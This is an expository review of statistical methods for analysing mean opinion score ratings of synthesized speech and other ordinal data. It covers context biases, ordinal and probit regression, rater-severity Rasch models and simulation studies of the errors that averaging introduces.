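Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured range-equalizing bias by repeating a large listening test with progressively fewer sources of speech. The original test covered 187 sources, mostly text-to-speech and voice conversion systems from more than a decade of research, along with some natural speech. They kept roughly the best-rated half for a new test, then the best half of those, and so on down to 11 sources, five of which were natural speech. The 200 new listeners were native English speakers, and each took part in only one of the new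 tests. They rated each sample on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good".

| Systems in the test | Listeners | Largest fall in MOS from the original test | Significant differences among the top 11 | Rank correlation with original scores, top 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | | 2 | |
| 93 | 64 | 1.05 | 11 | 0.83 |
| 46 | 64 | 1.11 | 17 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 48 | 0.89 | 25 | 0.63 |
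| 11 | 24 | 1.28 | 25 | 0.31 |

The score of a system from a 2011 speech synthesis competition fell the most, by 1.28 points, and the system came last among the final 11. None of those 11 systems had received a rating of 1 in the original test, but listeners gave many 1s in the smallest test. They did not recalibrate completely, since they still chose high ratings more often than low ones. Some of the falls could be regression to the mean, because the researchers selected systems that had scored well. But each original score was based on 304 ratings, so sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain a fall of more than a point.

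The smaller tests also separated the best systems more clearly. Among the eleven systems, the number of pairs with a significant difference rose from 2 to 25, out of 55. This probably overstates the gain, because the Mann-Whitney test that Cooper and Yamagishi used treats ratings as independent. A system's 304 ratings in the original test came from 304 people, while its 384 ratings in the smallest test came from 24 people who each rated it 16 times.

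Comparing scores from different papers is therefore risky. Cooper and Yamagishi cite Tacotron 2, a speech system that scored 4.53 in its original paper in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. The tests differed in their listeners, sentences and training data, among other things, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from being rated alongside better systems. In another case they cite, three systems from a 2013 competition scored a full point lower when listeners rated them alongside four modern ones, though the order of the three did not change.

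Listeners also tend to spread their ratings evenly along the scale, even when most of the recordings are close together in quality. This is called stimulus-spacing bias. Zieliński (2015) tested it in *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias* with 120 inexperienced listeners and a jazz-rock excerpt. He made the excerpt duller by removing varying amounts of its high frequencies, and assembled two sets of 11 versions. One set contained mostly lightly filtered versions and the other mostly heavily filtered ones, but they shared six versions, including the best and the worst.

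One of the shared versions, which kept frequencies up to 7 kHz, scored an average of 27.3 points higher on the 100-point scale among listeners who heard it with mostly worse versions. If listeners had ignored how much the versions differed in quality and spaced all 11 evenly from 0 to 100, this version would have scored 20 in the set where it was ninth best and 70 in the set where it was fourth best. The observed difference was a little over half of that 50-point gap. Earlier experiments with experienced listeners found maximum shifts of 22 and 17 points, so training may reduce the effect somewhat.

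Stimulus-spacing bias may also explain some of the near-linear use of scales. If the recordings are evenly spread in quality, listeners who simply space their ratings evenly will appear to be using the scale linearly. Balyka and Zielinski (2025), in *Exploring stimulus spacing bias in MUSHRA listening tests*, compared the influence of labels and recordings. More than 120 inexperienced listeners used scales with or without labels to rate sets of recordings skewed strongly towards one end of the quality range. The skewed sets distorted listeners' use of the scale more than the labels did.

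A spacing measured in one test may therefore be wrong for the next, even with the same labels and similar listeners. *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests (Part 2)* (Zielinski, 2016) reviews fifteen years of such data and concludes that the methods are inherently relative. It advises against judging quality by the label nearest to a score. A MOS of 4.0 would then not establish that a voice is "good", because the same voice might have scored 3.0 against stronger competitors. An earlier review, *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests* (Zielinski, Rumsey and Bech, 2008), puts the errors from all sources, including listeners' moods and expectations, at up to 40% of the scale's range.

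The usual remedy is to include very good and very bad examples in every test. According to the video software company Fora Soft, the ITU advises this in its current recommendation for television pictures because most methods are sensitive to the range and distribution of what people see. These anchors help to fix the ends of the scale but not the middle. In Zieliński's experiment, the 7 kHz version was one of the standard anchors, and its rating still moved by 27 points. Replacing the row of sliders with a single slider made no useful difference. Letting each listener rate only one recording can reduce the bias, but it requires far more listeners and may be less sensitive to small differences.

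### Context effects and ordinal methods

A method that uses only the order of ratings solves some of these problems. Suppose half of speech system D's sentences are as good as Zieliński's best version and half are as bad as his worst, while all of system E's sentences sound like the 7 kHz version. If listeners space their ratings completely evenly, D averages 50 in both tests, but E averages 20 in one and 70 in the other. Which system wins therefore depends on which other recordings the experimenter included. Listeners still put the recordings in the same order in both tests, so a sentence from D beats a sentence from E half the time in each, and a method that counts such wins gives the same answer.

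That protection depends on a scale fine enough to preserve the order. With five categories, a listener who has just heard some terrible speech may call two fairly good voices "good", although she would have rated them differently in a test without it. No later analysis can recover the difference between them. This probably happened in Cooper and Yamagishi's data, where a rank-based test found only two differences among the best 11 systems until the weaker systems were removed. The rank correlations in their table also fell, although the original test had not clearly separated the systems that changed places.

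Ordinal methods don't make scores from different tests comparable either. When a system's MOS falls by more than a point because of the other systems in the test, its median and its share of "good" ratings are likely to fall too. A regression for ordered categories can estimate the points at which raters switch from one category to the next, but if those points depend on which recordings are in the test, the estimates don't apply to a test with different recordings.

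### Replacing 1 to 5 with measured values

An analyst who doubts that the categories are equally spaced can give them unequally spaced scores, based on experiments on how people interpret the category labels. Sönning (2025), in *Custom scoring systems in ordinal data analysis*, found such scores in only one of 4,441 publications in linguistics journals from 2012 to 2022. In that paper, by Sharoff, raters judged how strongly a text belonged to a genre, such as news reporting. Sharoff deliberately left a large gap between the top category and the one below it, and scored that gap as twice the size of the other gaps.

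Sönning checked Sharoff's codes against three studies in which people had placed similar words on an 11-point intensity scale. On a range from 0 to 10, "very much" averaged 8.7, "somewhat" and "partly" 3.5, "slightly" 2.4, "hardly" 1.5 and "not" 0.4. Where a category combined two expressions, he averaged their positions. He then rescaled the results to run from 0 to 2.

| Category | Equal steps | Sharoff's codes | Codes from the word studies |
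|---|---|---|---|
| None or hardly at all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Somewhat or partly | 1.33 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Strongly or very much so | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The word studies support an even larger top step than Sharoff used. On Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure, Sharoff's codes have an unevenness of 0.25 and those from the word studies about 0.5, far above the typical values for numbered scales. Sönning concludes that equal steps would have misrepresented how people understand these labels. This strongly supports unequal codes if raters pay attention to the words, but the word studies don't show that they do.

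For speech ratings, that uncertainty can change the result. Suppose an analyst finds that "bad" and "poor" mean nearly the same thing and shrinks the step between them from 1 to 0.2, leaving the other steps at 1. System A's lead over system B grows from 0.05 to 0.13, because A's "bad" ratings now score only slightly below "poor". But if the listeners ignored the words and used five evenly spaced positions, the correction adds an error. Custom codes also can't account for disagreement between raters or for shifts caused by other recordings. They are more useful for checking the ranking, and the analyst should report whether it changes under measured codes.

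Another option is to write labels with known distances between them. For *Subjective Assessments of Legibility in Ancient Manuscript Images* (2021), researchers replaced the labels "excellent" to "bad" with the percentage of text in an area that was readable: 0–20%, 20–40%, and so on up to 80–100%. They describe the result as a true interval scale. The steps are equal in terms of readable text, but raters still have to estimate the percentages and may do so differently after seeing very clear or very damaged pages. An evaluator of synthetic speech could similarly ask what proportion of the words a listener understood. Such labels are harder to write for naturalness, which speech researchers often ask about, because it has no comparable unit.

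## How ordinal regression models ratings

Custom codes and percentage labels both fix the distances between categories before anyone analyses the ratings. Ordinal regression instead estimates from the ratings where listeners switch from one category to the next. It uses only the order of the categories, so coding them 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 gives the same results as coding them 1 to 5. However, it assumes how the judgments behind the ratings are distributed, and some conclusions depend on that assumption.

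### From latent quality to a category

In ordinal regression, a listener's impression of a sentence is a point on a continuous line from very bad to very good. Statisticians call this impression latent quality because nobody can observe it directly. It equals the system's average, $\eta$, plus normally distributed random variation. The line has no natural zero or unit, so analysts usually set the average of one system, the reference, to 0 and the standard deviation of the random variation to 1. A system with $\eta = 0.5$ is then half a standard deviation better on average than the reference system.

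Four thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2 < \tau_3 < \tau_4$, divide the line into five categories. The listener answers "bad" if her impression falls below $\tau_1$, "poor" if it falls between $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and so on up to "excellent" above $\tau_4$. If $\Phi(z)$ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$, the probability that she chooses category $i$ or lower is $\Phi(\tau_i - \eta)$. Subtracting the same probability for the category below gives

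$$P(Y = i) = \Phi(\tau_i - \eta) - \Phi(\tau_{i-1} - \eta)$$

with $\tau_0 = -\infty$ and $\tau_5 = \infty$. For example, with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.2 and 1.5, a system with $\eta = 0.5$ gets a "fair" with probability $\Phi(-0.3) - \Phi(-1.0) = 0.382 - 0.159 = 0.223$.

For a single system, the thresholds can be calculated from the proportions of ratings in each category. Of the 25 ratings that averaged 3.80 in the first listening test, 4% were "bad", 8% were "poor" or lower, 32% were "fair" or lower and 76% were "good" or lower. The thresholds are the points of a standard normal distribution with those proportions below them: −1.75, −1.41, −0.47 and 0.71. "Poor" then covers 0.35 standard deviations, "fair" 0.94 and "good" 1.17. With several systems, software searches for the thresholds and system effects that together make the observed ratings most probable.

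### Probit, logit and odds ratios

The probit model uses a normal distribution. The logit model uses the logistic distribution, which has a similar bell shape but heavier tails and a standard deviation of about 1.81. The two models usually fit about equally well. Logit coefficients are numerically larger, so a coefficient of 0.5 represents a smaller effect in the logit model than in the probit model.

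Logit effects have a convenient interpretation in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds of a rating above category $i$ are

$$\frac{P(Y > i)}{P(Y \le i)} = e^{\eta - \tau_i}$$

Raising $\eta$ by $b$ therefore multiplies these odds by $e^b$, the odds ratio, for every category $i$. Suppose 40% of the reference system's ratings are above "fair" and 10% are above "good", and a new system has an odds ratio of 2. The odds of a rating above "fair" double from 0.67 to 1.33, which raises the share to 57%. The odds of a rating above "good" rise from 0.11 to 0.22, and the share to 18%. An odds ratio of 2 nearly doubles the share of high ratings only when that share is small.

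### Compression near the top of the scale

With the thresholds −1.5, −0.5, 0.2 and 1.5, the probit formula gives these shares and averages:

| Latent quality | Bad | Poor | Fair | Good | Excellent | MOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 24.2% | 27.1% | 35.4% | 6.7% | 3.11 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 13.6% | 22.3% | 45.9% | 15.9% | 3.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 7.4% | 40.3% | 50.0% | 4.38 |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 3.0% | 27.3% | 69.1% | 4.65 |

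Raising latent quality from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.48 to the MOS. Raising it from 1.5 to 2.0 adds only 0.27, because half of the ratings are already "excellent" and can't go any higher. The gains would still differ if the thresholds were evenly spaced. With thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, they would be 0.48 and 0.30.

An engineer who adds the same component to a weak system and a strong one could therefore conclude that it helps the weak one almost twice as much, even though the two gains are equal on the latent scale. Compression does not reverse the order of two systems, because a higher $\eta$ always gives a higher expected MOS if the thresholds and the spread stay the same. Ratings also vary less near the ceiling, so an improvement there is easier to detect than the MOS suggests. The two gains are 0.47 and 0.41 when divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

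### Strict listeners and difficult sentences

In most listening tests, each person rates many sentences and many people rate each sentence. The model can allow for this by splitting $\eta$ into parts:

$$\eta = \beta_{\text{system}} + u_{\text{listener}} + v_{\text{sentence}}$$

Here $u$ is a listener's general tendency to rate high or low, and $v$ is how highly a sentence tends to be rated whichever system speaks it. Both are usually random effects, meaning the model treats them as draws from normal distributions and estimates how widely they vary. This pulls extreme estimates based on a few ratings towards the average and lets the standard errors account for the similarity between one person's ratings.

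Differences between participants can be larger than the effect under study. Syiem and Velloso reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people followed home fitness videos on displays mounted on three kinds of table and rated the physical demand from 0 to 10. Demand was 0.76 higher on the latent scale with a manually adjusted table than with an automatic one (p = .008). The standard deviation between participants was 1.37, so differences between them accounted for about 65% of the latent variance not explained by the type of table.

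Random effects also change the unit of measurement, so an effect from a model that includes them is not directly comparable to one from a model that doesn't. The 0.76 is in units of the variation within one participant, which the model sets to 1. In units of the combined variation within and between participants, it is about 0.45.

A random effect for a listener is equivalent to shifting all of her thresholds by the same amount. It cannot describe someone who avoids both "bad" and "excellent", and whose outer thresholds are further apart than other people's. Separate thresholds for each listener solve this, but they require many ratings per listener in every category. *Ordinal Models*, a set of workshop slides, illustrates the difficulty by fitting separate thresholds for each of six festivals to visitors' mood ratings, and describes this as "not a great idea". Only five visitors in the whole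 data set chose the lowest mood, and the 95% interval for one festival's lowest threshold runs from −15.4 to −1.7.

### Rater severity in many-facet Rasch models

Researchers in educational testing have long dealt with strict and lenient examiners, and their usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model. It compares neighbouring categories instead of splitting the scale in two at each threshold. For a system with quality $\theta$, an item with difficulty $\delta$ and a rater with severity $\alpha$,

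$$\log \frac{P(Y = k+1)}{P(Y = k)} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

Suppose quality is 1, difficulty is 0 and the threshold between "fair" and "good" is 0.5. For a lenient rater with severity −0.5, the right-hand side is 1, so "good" is $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as likely as "fair". For a strict rater with severity 0.5, the right-hand side is 0, so the two ratings are equally likely. The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced.

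Rater severity matters most when different raters judge different systems. If every rater scores both A and B, a strict rater lowers both scores and the comparison changes little. If strict raters score A more often than B, A's average will be too low relative to B's. The model can correct for this only if some raters have judged both systems, or if a chain of shared raters connects A and B through other systems. When one group rates only A and another rates only B, with no such connection, we can't tell from the ratings whether A is worse or its raters are stricter.

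Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, combined this model with one for pairwise comparisons to estimate a single ability for each language model from both scores and preferences. They fitted the joint model to MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. Correcting for the judge's biases changed the order of about one pair of language models in ten (Kendall's $\tau$ between the rankings before and after correction was 0.80).

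GPT-4 made the judgments in those data, so they are not evidence of how people rate. Katoch and colleagues also report biases toward answers in a particular position, longer answers and models from the judge's own family, which are different from severity. Their paper is more useful as a guide to building such a model than as evidence of how much severity distorts human ratings.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fit the model to human ratings. Three experts and five crowd workers rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as fluency. The estimates of summary quality had a reliability of 0.86, where 1 would mean no measurement error. But the model's predictions of individual ratings were typically off by 0.89 of a category (root mean square error), even after accounting for the summary, the rater and the quality being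 rated. Rater severity therefore explains only part of why people give different ratings.

According to *Rating the Raters* (2026), researchers in the Rasch tradition require the data to fit the model, and treat misfit as information about the items, the raters or the thing being measured. A speech evaluator who only wants a fair ranking has less reason to require this, and may prefer to relax the model.

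The basic model also assumes that each rater's severity stays constant and all raters are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lists these assumptions among the limits of existing versions, and notes that a rating may depend on what the rater judged before it. Cooper and Yamagishi's results on range-equalizing bias give reason to worry about this dependence.

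### Converting personal scales to a common one

In *How should we aggregate ratings?*, Raban (2024) corrects for differences in how people use a rating scale, without assuming a normal or logistic distribution. Suppose two people rate the same four films from 1 to 10. In ascending order, Ann's ratings are 3, 4, 5 and 7, and Ben's are 7, 8, 9 and 10. A 7 is Ann's highest rating and Ben's lowest, so it should not count the same from both.

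The method first builds a common scale by averaging the raters' scores at each rank, which here gives 5, 6, 7 and 8.5. This scale is a Wasserstein barycenter, the distribution that the raters' own distributions can reach with the least total movement, measured in squared distance. The method then replaces each rating with the common-scale value at the same rank, so Ann's 7 becomes 8.5 and Ben's 7 becomes 5. It averages the converted ratings for each film, giving 6.75 to a film that both rated 7, and then stretches these averages to match the spread of the common scale.

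If everyone puts the films in the same order, the final scores equal the plain averages. But if they disagree, plain averages can be wrong no matter how many people take part. In Raban's example, a minority who rate everything in reverse pull the averages towards the middle of the scale.

Raban tested the method on 46 million ratings of Japanese animation. Users gave the method's top 50 titles an average rating of 8.98, compared with 8.89 for the top 50 by plain average. The method's ranking agreed with the majority preference between pairs of titles 85.15% of the time, compared with 85.47% for the ranking by plain average. This is weak evidence for a practical advantage, and Raban says a randomised trial would be more convincing.

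The method also needs items to be allocated fairly among listeners. If one listener happened to hear the best systems, the conversion would treat her high ratings as generosity and lower them. The method does not solve the spacing problem either, because it averages numeric codes.

### Systems with different spreads

The basic model gives every system the same spread of latent quality. That is unrealistic for a system that produces both excellent and terrible sentences. The unequal-variance model adds a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each system:

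$$P(Y \le i) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_i - \eta}{\sigma}\right)$$

The model fixes one system's standard deviation at 1 to set the unit. For example, in the comparison of averages, system A had more ratings than system B at both ends of the scale. If B has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the model reproduces every cumulative share to within half a percentage point when A has an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 3.2, and the thresholds are −3.10, −1.64, −0.67 and 1.04.

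A's MOS was only 0.05 higher than B's, but on this latent scale A leads by one standard deviation of B's quality. The model attributes the many "excellent" ratings to sentences far above the top threshold. Because the scale has no rating above "excellent", the ratings give no direct evidence of how far above the threshold these sentences are. The estimate depends on the assumption that A's quality follows a normal curve beyond that threshold.

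*Ordinal Models* compares the two methods on real user ratings of two films. A t test finds one film significantly better, by 0.14 standard deviations, but an unequal-variance probit model finds it significantly worse, by 0.20. The slides describe the pair as cherry-picked, so the example shows only that such reversals exist. It doesn't show that the probit model is right, because Bond and Lang's objection applies when latent spreads differ, as they do here.

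### Use in research on human-computer interaction

Syiem and Velloso randomly sampled 100 papers from the 2024 CHI conference, the main venue for human-computer interaction research, and kept 94 that tested ordinal data. These papers contained 28 uses of predictive models, ten of them ordinal regressions. They also contained 257 omnibus tests, which test for any difference among several conditions at once, and 309 pairwise comparisons.

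Leaving aside the models and 39 comparisons that did not specify a test, 319 of the 527 tests relied on distances between categories. About half of those 319 were non-parametric:

| Test | Times used | Relies on distances between codes |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of variance, t tests and other parametric tests | 165 | Yes |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 61 | Yes |
| Aligned rank transform, omnibus | 60 | Yes |
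| Aligned rank transform, pairwise | 33 | Yes |
| Kruskal-Wallis | 70 | No |
| Friedman | 56 | No |
| Wilcoxon rank-sum | 34 | No |
| Dunn, Conover and other tests | 48 | No |

The aligned rank transform extends rank tests to experiments with several factors. Before ranking the ratings, it subtracts averages of the numbers used to code the response categories, so the ranks depend on those numbers. Some papers also changed assumptions between tests. The most common follow-up to a Friedman test, which uses only the order of the ratings, was the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also depends on the differences between their codes.

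Syiem and Velloso used ordinal regression to reanalyse a study by Fitton and colleagues in which people learned to assemble a puzzle in virtual reality. Some participants practised the task themselves, and others watched an avatar that did or did not resemble them. The original analysis of variance showed no significant differences on any of nine workload measures. In the ordinal probit model, people who watched an avatar resembling themselves reported 0.68 standard deviations less physical demand (p = .019) and 0.60 standard deviations more stress (p = .037) than those who practised.

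The logit version gives an odds ratio of 0.303 for physical demand, so the odds of a higher rating are about 70% lower for people who watched themselves than for those who practised. Syiem and Velloso interpret this as higher ratings being 70% less likely, but the probability falls by less than the odds. If half of the people who practised gave a rating above some level, the model would predict 23% among those who watched themselves, a fall of a little over half.

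The reanalysis is weak evidence that averaging hid a real effect. Nine measures with three comparisons each give 27 p-values, and if the conditions had no effect, one or two of them would be expected to fall below .05 by chance. Syiem and Velloso report two, without correcting for the number of comparisons. In a footnote, they report that a Kruskal-Wallis test of physical demand between the same two groups was not significant either. That test makes no assumption about the spacing between ratings, so the original use of averages can't fully explain why the results differ.

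### Checking the model's assumptions

The simplest check is to compare the share of each rating the model predicts with the share in the data. In the same virtual-reality study, 26 people who watched a minimally similar avatar rated the usefulness of the training. The fitted model predicts that 40% of them would choose 5 and 34% would choose 4, but 35% chose 5 and 46% chose 4. With so few people, this gap could easily be due to chance, but in a large evaluation it would suggest that the model fits poorly.

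Syiem and Velloso take 4 to be the model's most likely answer because this group's latent average falls between the thresholds for 4. This inference is unreliable because a category's probability also depends on how much of the latent scale it covers, and the top category has no upper limit.

The assumption most specific to this model is proportional odds, which means that a system's advantage is the same at every threshold. An analyst can test it by splitting the scale at each threshold and calculating a separate odds ratio for each split. For A compared with B, the odds ratio is 0.21 for a rating above "poor", 0.78 for a rating above "fair" and 5.67 for a rating above "good". No single number can summarise these ratios, but an ordered logit would still produce one and put A ahead, so an analyst should look at the separate splits before trusting it.

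The Brant test checks whether such odds ratios differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, a partial proportional odds model can give some variables a separate effect at each threshold, although it can produce negative probabilities if the effects differ too much. An analyst can also fit the unequal-variance model and see whether the estimated spreads differ.

More flexible models do not always predict better. *Ordinal Models* compares the moods of 1,160 festival visitors who had or had not taken hallucinogens in the previous day. Letting the spread of moods differ between the two groups did not improve predictions, and neither did letting the effect of hallucinogens differ at each step of the scale. None of the 184 people who had taken hallucinogens chose either of the two lowest moods, so the data contained almost no information about effects at that end of the scale.

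The assumption that groups share the same thresholds is harder to check. An analyst can let some thresholds differ between groups and see whether the fit improves. But raising all of a group's thresholds by the same amount has the same effect on the ratings as lowering quality by that amount. Suppose two laboratories test different systems, and listeners in one are stricter because they also heard natural speech. No regression can separate strictness from quality in those data, so the laboratories need to share some recordings or listeners.

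Comparing a probit model with a logit model is only a weak test of the choice of latent distribution. Both models assume a symmetric, bell-shaped distribution, so similar results from the two show little about how the results would change if latent quality were skewed or had two peaks.

### Where the equal units come from

Ordinal regression estimates uneven distances between categories, which can make it look as though the model has discovered the true spacing. The estimated distances depend on the assumed distribution. The 25 ratings from the first listening test give the following widths for three categories, with the width of "good" set to 1:

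| Assumed distribution of latent quality | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.29 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Logistic | 0.39 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Extreme value, with a long tail of low values | 0.55 | 1.17 | 1 |

All three models fit the 25 ratings perfectly, because four thresholds can reproduce any set of shares in five categories. The models differ on whether "fair" is narrower or wider than "good", and these ratings can't show which model is right. Anyone who rejects the codes 1 to 5 because nobody measured the spacing can object to the latent scale for the same reason.

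Ratings of several systems give some grounds for choosing a distribution, because the systems may differ by a simple shift along the line under one distribution but not under another. However, a good fit shows only that shifts describe the ratings well, not that two shifts of the same size are equal improvements in quality.

When systems differ only by a shift, the better one stochastically dominates the other, and the assumed distribution affects only the size of its lead. When their spreads differ, as with A and B, the assumed distribution can also determine which system ranks higher.

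In the compression example, the gains from 0 to 0.5 and from 1.5 to 2.0 are equal only on the scale where latent quality is normally distributed. An analyst could stretch the top of that scale, and move the thresholds with it, until the second gain was twice the first, without changing any predicted rating.

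## Simulation studies of errors from averaging

When a t test and an ordinal regression disagree about two real systems, researchers can't tell from the ratings alone which is right, because they don't know the systems' latent quality. In a simulation, they choose the latent averages, spreads and thresholds for two invented systems, generate ratings from them, and analyse the same ratings with both methods. Repeating this many times shows how often each method gives the wrong conclusion.

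A simulation tests a method only under the conditions the researcher chooses. Some simulations have found serious errors from averaging and others almost none, mostly because the researchers generated the ratings differently and had different definitions of an error.

### Equal averages with unequal spreads

The best-known warning is Liddell and Kruschke's *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018). They use "metric" for methods, such as the t test, that treat the codes as evenly spaced amounts. They searched three leading psychology journals for articles that mentioned "Likert", and every one that analysed ordinal data used a metric model. *Ordinal Models* gives the number of articles as 68.

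Taking an ordered probit model as the truth, Liddell and Kruschke demonstrated three kinds of error. In a false alarm, the metric analysis detects a difference between groups whose latent averages are equal. In a miss, it fails to detect a real difference. In an inversion, it rates the group with the lower latent average higher. A chart in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* shows how all three can arise when groups differ in latent spread as well as latent average.

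Suppose four speech systems share the evenly spaced thresholds −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so that uneven spacing cannot affect the results. System G has a latent standard deviation of 1, and the other three have 2.

| System | Latent average | Latent standard deviation | Expected MOS | Error in comparison with G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1.00 | 1 | 3.93 | |
| H | 1.00 | 2 | 3.67 | False alarm |
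| J | 1.20 | 2 | 3.79 | Inversion |
| K | 1.43 | 2 | 3.93 | Miss |

G and H have the same latent average, but H's sentences vary more. Its best sentences are far above the top threshold but still score only 5, while its worst can score 2 or 1. The scale therefore cuts off more of H's variation at the top than at the bottom. If both latent averages were 0, halfway between the outer thresholds, the effects at the two ends would cancel and both systems would score 3.00.

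With 100 independent ratings per system, a t test would give a significant difference between G and H in about a third of experiments, even in Welch's version, which allows for unequal spreads. Collecting more ratings makes this error more likely. It would occur in about 88% of experiments with 400 ratings per system and in more than 99% with 1,000.

G's average rating is still higher than H's, as the t test indicates, so the result misleads only someone who takes it as evidence about latent averages.

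According to Liddell and Kruschke, averaging ratings of several qualities doesn't help either. The table suggests why. If listeners rate G and H on ten items that all behave this way, each item shows the same false gap of 0.26, and so does their average. Averaging also removes some of the random variation around the gap, which makes a false alarm more likely. The errors would cancel only if some items placed the two systems in the lower half of the scale, where the distortion is reversed.

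They also found these errors in tests for interactions, which check whether one factor changes the effect of another. A false interaction can appear even when the spreads are equal, because compression near the top of the scale can turn equal latent gains into unequal MOS gains.

They warn that nothing in a metric analysis reliably reveals the problem. Unequal standard deviations in the ratings, such as 0.92 for G and 1.38 for H, don't prove that the latent spreads differ, because ratings also bunch together when a system improves towards the ceiling.

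### A reversal between two films

Their example from real data uses star ratings. A blog post by Kruschke, *Which movie (treatment, group) is better?* (2018), compares two films, numbered 5 and 6. The t test favours film 6 and the ordered probit model favours film 5, each by a clear margin. According to the data in *Ordinal Data Analysis*, film 5 is *Miss Sloane*, which received 180 one-star ratings, 60 two-star, 48 three-star, 120 four-star and 793 five-star, for an average of 4.07.

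A reader who commented on the post found it hard to see how film 6 could be worse than film 5. Film 6 had about ten times as many ratings, but otherwise differed mainly in having a smaller share of one-star and a larger share of four-star ratings.

We can reproduce the reader's puzzle by supposing that a tenth of the people who rated *Miss Sloane* changed their rating from one star to four. We fix the units by setting the lowest threshold at 1.5 and the highest at 4.5, then choose the latent average and standard deviation that match the shares of one-star and five-star ratings.

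| Ratings of *Miss Sloane* | One star | Five stars | Average rating | Latent average | Latent standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 15% | 66% | 4.07 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| After a tenth move from one star to four | 5% | 66% | 4.37 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

Some viewers now like the film more and nobody likes it less, yet its latent average falls by one unit. The many one-star ratings implied a very wide normal curve, and a wide curve with 66% of its area above the top threshold must have its centre far above that threshold. Removing most of the one-star ratings narrows the curve and lowers its centre. The middle thresholds hardly change (2.4 and 3.1 before, 2.4 and 2.9 after), so a model with the same thresholds for both versions would fit nearly as well.

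The altered ratings stochastically dominate the recorded ones, so here the average gives the more sensible ranking. An inversion in a simulation is an error because the researcher generated the ratings from a normal curve. In real ratings, the same disagreement may arise because the assumption of a normal curve is wrong.

In a reply to the comment, Kruschke agreed that the latent average shouldn't be the only guide to a film's quality, since the spread also matters. He added that these data are very hard to interpret because people choose which films to rate.

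Kruschke had earlier ruled out Bayesian methods as the explanation for such reversals. The first comparisons set ordinary t tests against a Bayesian ordinal model, but *Don't treat ordinal data as metric* (2018) gives metric and ordinal models the same Bayesian structure and applies both to 30 films. The ordinal model still places film 10 well above film 26, and the metric model does the opposite. The ordinal model also fits the shares of each star rating much better. This is good evidence against treating star ratings as normally distributed numbers, but it doesn't show that people should choose films by their latent averages.

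### Statistical power in evaluations of generated text

*What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data*, by Howcroft and Rieser, contains the main simulation for generated text. It follows a 2020 study of statistical power by Card and colleagues, who found that human evaluations of language systems were often too small to detect realistic differences. Card and colleagues recommended linear mixed-effects models, which allow for strict raters and difficult texts but predict the numeric codes directly. They also used such a model to generate their simulated ratings, which were therefore interval data.

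Howcroft and Rieser first fitted ordered probit models to existing evaluations so that their simulated ratings would resemble real ones. They report using six datasets, although their appendix lists seven, with about 3,000 to 41,000 ratings each. In three, crowdworkers rated the typicality of text from a language model, a summariser and a chatbot. Another three contained ratings of restaurant descriptions, and one of these came from repeating an earlier study with better instructions. The last had expert ratings of fluency on a five-point scale. The other scales had six points, and the main simulations used only those.

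The fitted models supplied the distances between thresholds and the amount of variation among raters and among texts. The researchers then simulated comparisons of two systems, varying four things:

- 3 or 10 ratings per text
- 50, 100 or 500 items per system
- low, average or high variation among raters and texts
- a true difference of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the average distance between thresholds

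Howcroft and Rieser ran 100 simulated experiments in each of these 72 conditions. Each simulated participant rated 25 items and never saw the same item from both systems, which is closer to normal practice than Card and colleagues' assumption that every participant rates everything. They fitted an ordinal and a linear mixed-effects model to the same ratings and counted how often each showed a significant difference at the 5% level.

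The ordinal model had more power in every plotted comparison. Its advantage was largest when the true difference was small or the variation high, and 50 items analysed with the ordinal model gave about as much power as 100 with the linear one. In an appendix that added more extreme levels of variation, based on the fluency data, the advantage nearly disappeared when variation was very low and grew when it was very high.

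Howcroft and Rieser also estimated differences between real systems in the original datasets. Nine of the 12 were smaller than 0.46 on the latent scale, which is three quarters of a typical distance between thresholds. By their calculation, a study with 100 items and three ratings per text needs an ordinal model to detect a difference of that size with 80% power, unless variation is low. An earlier survey found that 100 items and four raters were typical. Since most researchers don't use ordinal models, Howcroft and Rieser conclude that most human evaluations are too small to detect typical differences.

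### How much of the advantage is real

The analysis that performed best used an ordered probit model, the same type of model that generated the simulated ratings. In *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*, Šimkovic, Träuble and Hutson (2019) object to an earlier study with the same design because a model that generated the data will trivially fit them better than an unrelated model. The comparison therefore gives an upper limit on what the model can achieve. An analyst with real ratings doesn't know what process produced them.

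A more serious gap is that Howcroft and Rieser report no false-positive rate, either in the paper or in its appendices. The smallest difference they simulated was a quarter of a threshold distance, so they had no condition with two equal systems. Higher power is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate, because a test can gain power simply by calling more results significant. Suppose a test with a true false-positive rate of 5% detects some difference half the time. A test of the same data that nominally uses the 5% level but really gives 10% false positives would detect it about 62% of the time, without using any more information from the ratings.

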